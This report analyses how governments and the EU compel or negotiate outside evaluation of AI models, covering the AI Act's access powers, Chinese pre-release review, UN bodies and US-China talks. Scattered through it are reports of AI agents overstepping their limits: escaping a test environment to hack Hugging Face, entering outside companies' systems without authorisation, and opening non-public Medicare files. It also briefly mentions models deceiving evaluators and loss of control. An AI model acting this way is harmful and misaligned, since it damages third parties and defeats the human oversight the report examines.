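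China has admitted American inspectors dozens of times, which shows that a government will sometimes accept inspections by a rival. But the companies they visited did not handle the country's most sensitive computing. According to Export Compliance Daily, the four that BIS cleared in December 2023 included a maker of oscillators, a laser company and a state-owned manufacturer of heavy machinery. China let American officials confirm where ordinary industrial goods had gone, which is far less intrusive than letting them see what Alibaba's or the army's chips are computing.

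## Observed responses: legal duties to let outsiders evaluate AI models

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest AI evaluation requirement in force that applies to foreign companies. Most of the advanced developers whose models it lets EU regulators test are American.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. All developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text.

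Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses this risk. The cluster of 30,000 chips described earlier would pass this threshold in less than ten days. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it that it thinks is dangerous. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks that concern the Commission: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental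 rights.

Developers do most of this testing themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's wording is less strict: it requires developers to evaluate their models, while a voluntary code of practice calls for independent testers, with some exceptions. The Commission is the outside evaluator that developers cannot legally refuse.

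The European Commission's AI Office starts by asking for documents. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office request access to the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. This access may match or exceed what the developer's own employees can see. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

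The Commission may also require the developer to turn off any logging of the testers' activity. This makes the test more reliable, because the developer can't learn the questions and prepare a model to pass them. It also increases the developer's exposure, since the developer can't check what else the testers looked at.

The developer has some protections. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with that developer or any other in the previous 12 months, and experts must keep what they learn confidential. A developer can object that an expert lacks independence or the necessary skills, but it cannot veto the expert.

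A developer that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings.

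### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and used the mildest of them within weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

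Chinese companies were among the recipients of the Commission's security requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Some developers received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, Virkkunen said in an interview reported in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). By November, every company she had asked about security had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

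By then the Commission had more specific questions. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers "to get their house in order" and that recalls were possible in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

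In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report without verifying it, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since.

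Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, even honest reporting cannot give a regulator the full picture. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. They also want the Commission to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. As of late November, the Commission had announced none of these.

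The Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But it has few staff for this work. Virkkunen said in June that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them working on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report from the autumn, puts the total at about 125.

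### Two gaps in the mandate

The incidents that prompted the November questions happened during testing, and the Act may not cover testing. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

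The text partly supports each side. The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends once a model is on the market, so it would not obviously protect further tests of that model. It also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could describe an agent breaking into a real company. But the developer never meant to test the agent there, and a court might well decide that an accidental escape is not such a test. Regnier's criterion, an effect on the internal market, does not appear in Article 2(8). Given the exclusion, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) goes further than the text clearly supports when it claims that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

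The American government created the other gap. It had restricted the distribution abroad of Anthropic's Mythos model, which has strong hacking abilities, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got permission to test the model only after months of negotiation, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

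Those talks began before the Commission could compel access, but the new powers might not have helped much. If the US government forbids a developer to sell a model in Europe, the Commission has little leverage because the developer has no European sales of that model to lose. European regulators may therefore have the weakest claim to test the models they worry about most.

### Washington's objections and the developers' split

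American officials objected to European AI regulation before the Commission could enforce it. Vice President J. D. Vance criticised it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That spring the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft code of practice. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies, and to restrict their access to American chips. In December his trade representative named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that might face restrictions in return.

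The 2025 threats were mainly about digital taxes and the EU's rules for online platforms, so they are only indirect evidence of how strongly the US objects to AI evaluation. The threat to withhold chips is still notable because the US would be using its control over compute against a government that regulates US companies.

Developers from the same country responded differently. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, particularly the copyright chapter.

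Most of the leading American developers signed a European code of practice that asks for outside testers, against their own government's advice, and xAI found the testing easier to accept than the copyright rules. Chip monitoring has produced no such pattern. Signing added little burden, however, because a company that refuses must still comply with the EU AI Act by some other means. A signature therefore shows that a company preferred a predictable way of complying to an unpredictable one, but not that it would hand over its weights.

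The Commission replied to the tariff threats by insisting on the EU's sovereign right to regulate its own market. In July 2025, it rejected a request from dozens of European executives for a two-year pause of the AI Act, but four months later it proposed a pause for part of the Act.

### What Brussels postponed

Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, announced "targeted amendments" to the AI Act in a November 2025 interview (Kroet, 2025, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*). The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. These rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts (Legal 500, 2026, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*). The official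 reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the required authorities.

The Omnibus left the start date of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. Those powers took effect less than two weeks after the Commission published the regulation that lets it ask for weights and switch off logs.

The delay is hard to explain by American pressure alone. If the Commission had mainly wanted to placate Washington, it would have delayed its powers to inspect OpenAI and Anthropic. Instead, it delayed rules that also burdened European manufacturers, banks and hospitals. European companies had lobbied for the delay, and the standards were late. American pressure may still have helped, since it gave Brussels another reason to want a simpler rulebook.

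Pressure is more likely to affect how the Commission uses its powers. The EU official who spoke to AFP said the bloc may hesitate to use them fully against American companies because Europe depends on American technology. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, and in July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. But Europe could fine Google over its search results without risking its supply of chips or its access to the next AI model. Banning a leading AI model would hurt European users immediately, and the US government could respond with the export controls it has already used on Mythos.

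### China's review before release

China also examines models before the public can use them. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, says a company's duties depend on whether it offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to pass a security assessment and file its model with the authorities before launch. Regulators can inspect the training data, the labels people have added to it, and the algorithms. After launch, the company has further duties, such as labelling AI-generated content.

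Much of this review concerns the content a model produces. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical standard under which developers should test models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass such a test and still be able to break into a hospital's computers.

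Chinese officials have since begun to address those dangers too. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in 2026, mentions models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and Zhao points out that it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to watch a model being trained. A company that trains a powerful model for its own use, or only releases the weights for download, may also fall outside the binding rules, because it is not clearly offering a service to the public.

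The Chinese system keeps foreign developers out more than it inspects them. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), China has approved no American model for public use, and American companies officially bar Chinese users. No American developer has therefore had to decide whether to show Chinese regulators its training data.

Americans, by contrast, can test Chinese models without a treaty, inspectors or consent, because Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own machines. Such tests cover only the published models. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. If it does, outsiders will lose the one way they now have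 to evaluate Chinese models freely, and Beijing will have to decide whether to offer another.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal would bring outsiders in much earlier. An independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory with an employee's access, follow each model's training, and test whether the model had crossed agreed danger thresholds. Soares reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's wider call to slow down. No American law requires embedded evaluators.

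| Arrangement | Who examines the model | What they can see | When | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts | Up to weights, source code and anything employees see | After the model goes on the EU market, and possibly before | Not without risking fines or a ban |
| Chinese rules on public services | Chinese regulators | Training data, labels and algorithms | Before launch and afterwards | Only by not offering the service to the public |
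| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators | Training as it happens, with an employee's access | Throughout development | Yes |
| National AI institutes | Government scientists | What the developer agrees to show | Often before release | Usually |

The EU's rules and Amodei's proposal provide similarly deep access but differ in timing, which was crucial in the incidents of 2026. An on-site evaluator might have noticed agents attacking Hugging Face as it happened, whereas four months later the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been.

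Early access also exposes more, because someone who follows a model's training sees failed experiments, future plans and the methods that give a developer its lead. A company might trust an evaluator it helped choose with this information, and its government might accept one from an allied country. Washington seems much less likely to admit evaluators employed by Beijing. Because Amodei also wants to block chip sales to China, Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the proposal's competitive effects as well as its safety benefits.

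### Evaluation by consent

Most government evaluation of AI models still depends on voluntary agreement. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and others followed. An international network of such bodies launched in San Francisco in November 2024 without China. Its ten initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

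In the network's first joint tests, institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and compared how their results differed. A second round, led by Singapore, tested models in ten languages, and a third in 2025 tested agents, including whether they leaked private data or helped with fraud. The exercises improved shared methods while revealing little secret information. The models in the first two rounds had published weights, so no company had to give a foreign government special access and no member had to reveal what it knew about its own country's most dangerous systems.

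Network members have kept the more sensitive work bilateral or national. The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and decide what to publish. Other members have no right to the full results. A small member such as Kenya therefore gains training and a say in how tests should work, but gets no independent view of whether new American models are safe.

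The purpose of these bodies has also changed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the Commerce Department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The narrower, more technical purpose kept the United States in the network while its government opposed most AI regulation. But the American center, one of the network's leading members, now has instructions to resist the kind of mandate its tests could support.

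The White House has applied the same preference for consent at home. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. No court can enforce it, and the Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. Washington has therefore endorsed outside checks on companies' work, but without a role for foreign regulators. This makes it harder for American officials to argue that outside scrutiny is harmful in itself, and shifts their dispute with Brussels to who does the checking and whether a company can refuse.

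### Whether incidents raise demand

The European evidence is mixed on whether suffering an AI incident makes a government want outside evaluation more. The Commission had planned its powers years before the Hugging Face attack, and its August requests covered duties that already existed. The November questions responded directly to the incidents, as did a special October meeting on loss of control held by the European Commission's scientific panel, which advises on the Act. But Benifei and the signatories of the open letter had favoured strict rules all along. The incidents have given supporters of evaluation better arguments, but have not yet been shown to change opponents' minds.

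Australia is a more useful case because it had no comparable mandate. In December 2025 the government set aside earlier plans for mandatory AI guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. An OpenAI agent later opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australia suffered harm from a model that it had no special power to inspect, built by a company in an allied country.

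Canberra's options after such a breach would show different things about its views. Any victim of a data breach would ask OpenAI for an account of what happened or for proof that the files are safe. Asking for its institute to test the next model before release would be a demand for evaluation, but OpenAI could decline. Only a law that compels access would bring Australia close to the European position, and with a market of about 28 million people it would have far less leverage than the EU. A developer could decide that Australian sales were not worth the exposure. Countries of this size have more reason to rely on tests by larger allies, or to join a common mandate, than to impose their own.

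### Why evaluation meets a different resistance

So far, the US government has responded to evaluation mandates by threatening tariffs, while companies have complied carefully. Chip monitoring has led host states to bargain and China to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. The difference between these responses is only partly due to what inspectors would see.

Bargaining power explains much of the difference between these responses. Singapore and Malaysia depend on the United States for chips. The United States is responding to a customer, the European Union, and can retaliate by imposing tariffs or withholding chips or models, so it can risk objecting loudly. A state's tone may therefore reflect its bargaining position more than how strongly it opposes inspection.

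The duties also fall on different parties. The AI Act applies to companies that choose to sell in Europe, and it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. OpenAI can answer a questionnaire without the US government's permission and without revealing anything about the American armed forces. Inspecting a data centre, by contrast, requires the host government to let foreign officials onto its territory, and its military may use the same data centre.

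Developers also lose less by refusing than countries do. A developer that finds the Act intolerable can keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere, but a country that loses access to advanced chips has nowhere else to buy them in quantity. The option to withhold a model gives developers some protection against excessive demands and gives the Commission a reason not to make them.

These responses came before the Commission had used its strongest powers. Companies have answered written questions, which expose much less than a data-centre inspection would. The Commission can also ask for a model's weights, but had not publicly done so by early December 2026. If it requests the weights of an American model, the developer will have to decide whether to give a foreign public body a copy of its most valuable asset, and the US government may treat the transfer as an export that needs its approval.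 The resistance could then look much more like China's resistance to chips that report their own location.

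## Official statements: what governments say they would accept

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the UN texts that governments have approved give nobody the right to inspect a model or a data centre.

### A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue

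In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating two bodies that deal only with civilian AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss cooperation and share best practices, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. It meets for up to two days a year, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write an annual report based on existing research. Neither body can make a developer or a government hand over information.

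The United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. Its representative objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind" and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted for them, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

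The vote is weak evidence about support for inspection, because 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote and the rest were voting on a list of researchers. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The vote is better evidence about the United States, which cited sovereignty in opposing a body without inspection powers and would presumably object more strongly to one that had them.

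In September the panel published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A government without its own AI institute could use it to understand the incident. But the panel works from existing research, so it depends on what companies, victims and other investigators choose to disclose.

### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China, India, Brazil and the African Union Commission, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. It therefore seems that Britain wanted the text to demand more on security, while the United States wanted it to call for less regulation.

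A year later, the United States, China, Britain and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration. It promotes wide access to AI and the sharing of tools and benchmarks through voluntary measures. During the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States "totally rejects global governance of artificial intelligence", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The two positions were compatible because the declaration gave no institution any power over the United States.

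### The Security Council in September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Council can bind UN members, whereas the General Assembly can only make recommendations on such questions. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a Council decision, so the Council cannot impose inspection on the United States or China, the leading AI powers, without that country's agreement.

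The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, while Kratsios opposed a global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

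The most specific request for verification came from a company executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast way to report incidents. Both men asked for more international coordination than their own government would accept.

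The table sorts the main positions by the kind of oversight each government or group has said it supports.

| Government or group | Kind of oversight | What it has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding, under its own law | Passed the AI Act and welcomed the UN panel |
| France | Binding in principle | Called for an international framework to regulate AI |
| Britain, Canada | More than companies' own controls, form unspecified | Called for government action or international frameworks |
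| Group of 77 and China | International frameworks, form unspecified | Asked for fair inclusion of developing countries |
| China | UN rules, with no inspection terms | Proposed a global standard for testing models' cyber risks |
| Russia | UN talks open to all states | Opposed rules set by a Western group |
| India | Mainly voluntary exchange | Hosted the New Delhi summit and endorsed its declaration |
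| United States | Voluntary exchange | Supported sharing best practices and rejected a global regulator |
| Paraguay | Neither, judging by one vote | Voted against the UN panel |

In these statements, no government offers to let foreign inspectors into its own data centres. The EU comes closest to applying its demands to itself, since the Commission can test a European developer such as France's Mistral on the same terms as an American one. But the Commission is not a foreign body to France in the way it is to the United States.

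### The American case against a global regulator

The United States once supported UN work on AI. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which passed without a vote. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account. He repeated this position in New Delhi and again at the Security Council in 2026. On 19 November President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

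American officials give several reasons, one of them democratic. Kratsios said that the American people's representatives would make the rules for Americans, and told other governments to do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). This advice is difficult to reconcile with American chip controls, which restrict the customers a Malaysian data centre may serve under a rule that Malaysia's parliament did not write. Washington has also objected to the EU's AI Act, which European representatives passed for Europeans.

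Kratsios also doubts that the UN is competent. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted international bodies to help countries build their own expertise instead. Few people would claim that the UN could inspect a frontier laboratory today, but the IAEA had to recruit and train its inspectors too, so the UN's lack of expertise is a better argument for starting slowly than for never starting.

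The competition argument best explains American policy. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A state that expects to stay ahead gains little from an arrangement that warns its rival about its progress, as the earlier numerical example showed. Trump also said he would not stifle the growth of a technology that might become bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

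Washington doesn't object to verification as such. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The United States says it has no biological weapons to give up, so it would gain from such a system, but it would have more to reveal than any other country if AI itself were subject to verification.

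Kratsios seems to worry more about what UN bodies might become than about what they do now. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. This would explain why the United States voted against a panel that only writes reports.

### China: equal sovereignty under the United Nations

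Chinese officials have been consistent about who should make the rules. In December 2024, Fu told the Security Council that a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to China Daily (2024). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that monopolies and restrictions would make AI an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone* (Cairns, 2025). That September, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu welcomed the UN's new panel and dialogue as "important platforms" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

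Beijing has also founded its own organisation. Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in November 2025 and said it could set governance rules, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

The same month, China submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on cyber security. Tao and Sun (2026) describe it in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China says every country has the right to choose its own path in AI and its own suppliers, and it rejects technological monopolies and "exclusive arrangements". It also proposes a global standard and system for testing how much cyber risk large AI models pose.

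This last proposal is the closest China has come to endorsing outside evaluation. Under a common standard, each government could test its own companies' models and announce a rating, which would expose almost nothing but would require other countries to trust the result. Or an international team could run the tests, which would expose much more. Tao and Sun do not specify in their summary who would do the testing, and the proposal covers only cyber risks.

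These Chinese texts neither accept nor rule out inspection on Chinese territory. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Despite its commitment to sovereignty, China has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspection rules are the same for all members. An AI treaty with equal terms would therefore resolve China's stated objection, but not any worry about what inspectors might learn.

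Critics see China's diplomacy as a way to gain influence. An analysis in Just Security, an American site on law and security, says that China presents itself as a champion of multilateralism in opposition to American export controls. *Reading between the lines*, from the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, describes AI as "geopolitical infrastructure" for China, similar to its Belt and Road programme of foreign investment. The Chinese proposals partly support this reading. A ban on exclusive arrangements would forbid American chip controls, and a new organisation based in Shanghai would give Beijing a leading role.

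A proposal can be sincere even when it serves a country's interests, as American support for nuclear inspections was. The bigger problem is that China's position currently requires no concessions. As long as the United States refuses any global system, China can support one without saying which data centres it would open to inspectors. If a future American government agreed to negotiate, China would have to decide which, if any, to open, and that decision would be much better evidence of what it would accept than its position papers are.

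China has been more guarded about military AI. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the use of AI by armed forces an irreversible trend and spoke of responsible use, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Because the same chips can do military and civilian work, a Chinese promise that covered only civilian AI would be hard for anyone else to check.

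### Russia

Russia shares China's preference for forums in which every state has a vote. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, Russia's UN mission argued in September 2026 that Western countries dominate the Security Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach to AI, at the expense of more inclusive forums. Russia can veto any binding measure the Council proposes, so it may have been worried about the Council's influence on later rules.

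In November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian-drafted AI resolution over Western opposition, according to Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, in the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). General Assembly resolutions don't bind members to admit inspectors, so Russia risked little by proposing one. Its conduct under American export controls is better evidence of what it would accept. In 2022 it blocked end-use checks, and BIS then blacklisted nine Russian companies.

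### Access, capacity and dependence

Many developing countries want a share of AI before they discuss limits on it. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 mostly developing countries. According to the United Nations' summary of the meeting, Uruguay asked for international frameworks that would give developing countries a fair say in global AI governance. Iran wanted impartial scientific guidance for these countries, and China asked the panel to make building their capacity a core issue.

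The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy similarly concentrates on skills, data and infrastructure, and a 2025 African summit in Kigali proposed a $60 billion AI fund. Most African countries have no large data centres to inspect, so accepting inspection would expose almost nothing. They have more reason to worry about the limits that might come with it. A cap on training runs would stop a country that has never trained a large model from starting, while countries that already have one could keep theirs. India has objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds.

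In July 2025 Brazil hosted a summit of the BRICS group, which includes Russia, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia and the Emirates. In a statement, the group's leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, defended national sovereignty and asked for fair access to technology. India and the Emirates have since signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration. Signing both is useful to a country that wants American chips and a voice at the UN, and does not oblige it to admit inspectors.

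Some richer middle powers speak more about danger. On 18 November 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah. Canada has its own AI researchers and companies but depends on American chips. Like Britain, it would probably accept evaluation by a group of allies more readily than by a body in which China and Russia had a say.

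### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios tried to reassure countries that worried about dependence. He said complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic, and that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people. He argued that countries should buy the best products now rather than wait until they had tried and failed to build everything themselves.

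On 12 June the American government used national security powers to block foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It did so through the licence requirement described earlier, which applied to every foreign person. Anthropic abruptly suspended both models worldwide, according to a Reuters report cited by Tao and Sun. An online service cannot easily confirm each user's nationality, which may be why the company cut off Americans too.

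The foreign experts at the Stanford and Carnegie workshop in the month of the order were more concerned about an American "kill switch" than about the danger of the models, and European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence from the United States. The order could instead have persuaded other governments that the models were dangerous, since a government rarely stops one of its leading companies from selling its best product.

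Their reaction was reasonable given what they could observe. Foreign users knew at once that they had lost access and that being an ally had not protected them, so importing governments had direct experience of their dependence. They had to take Washington's word for how dangerous the models were because they could not check for themselves. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation to get permission to test Mythos.

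The two interpretations lead to different policies. A government worried about danger would ask to test the next model before its release. One worried about dependence would look for another supplier, and Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download and run. According to The Indian Express, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Tao and Sun quote a Chinese professor, Wang Yiwei, who says China has the only system truly independent of America's.

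Importing states may ask for guaranteed supply in return for accepting any monitoring, because otherwise they would open their data centres to a supplier that could still cut them off.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen: the American-Chinese dialogue

The US government rejects global rules on AI but has been willing to discuss AI risks with the Chinese government. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time.

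Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, says the meeting made discussion of AI more pragmatic. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. At the end of that visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

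Trump and Xi had planned to work out the details in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism that the two men agreed on. Press reports have mentioned "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the phrase commits neither government to anything until they publish what the guardrails are.

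The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to The Straits Times. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer commitment covers more decisions but is less clear, because a human is involved whether an officer spends an hour checking a computer's choice of target or approves 50 targets in a minute. An inspector could not tell these cases apart by examining the weapon or the software, and no government is likely to let a rival watch its command posts.

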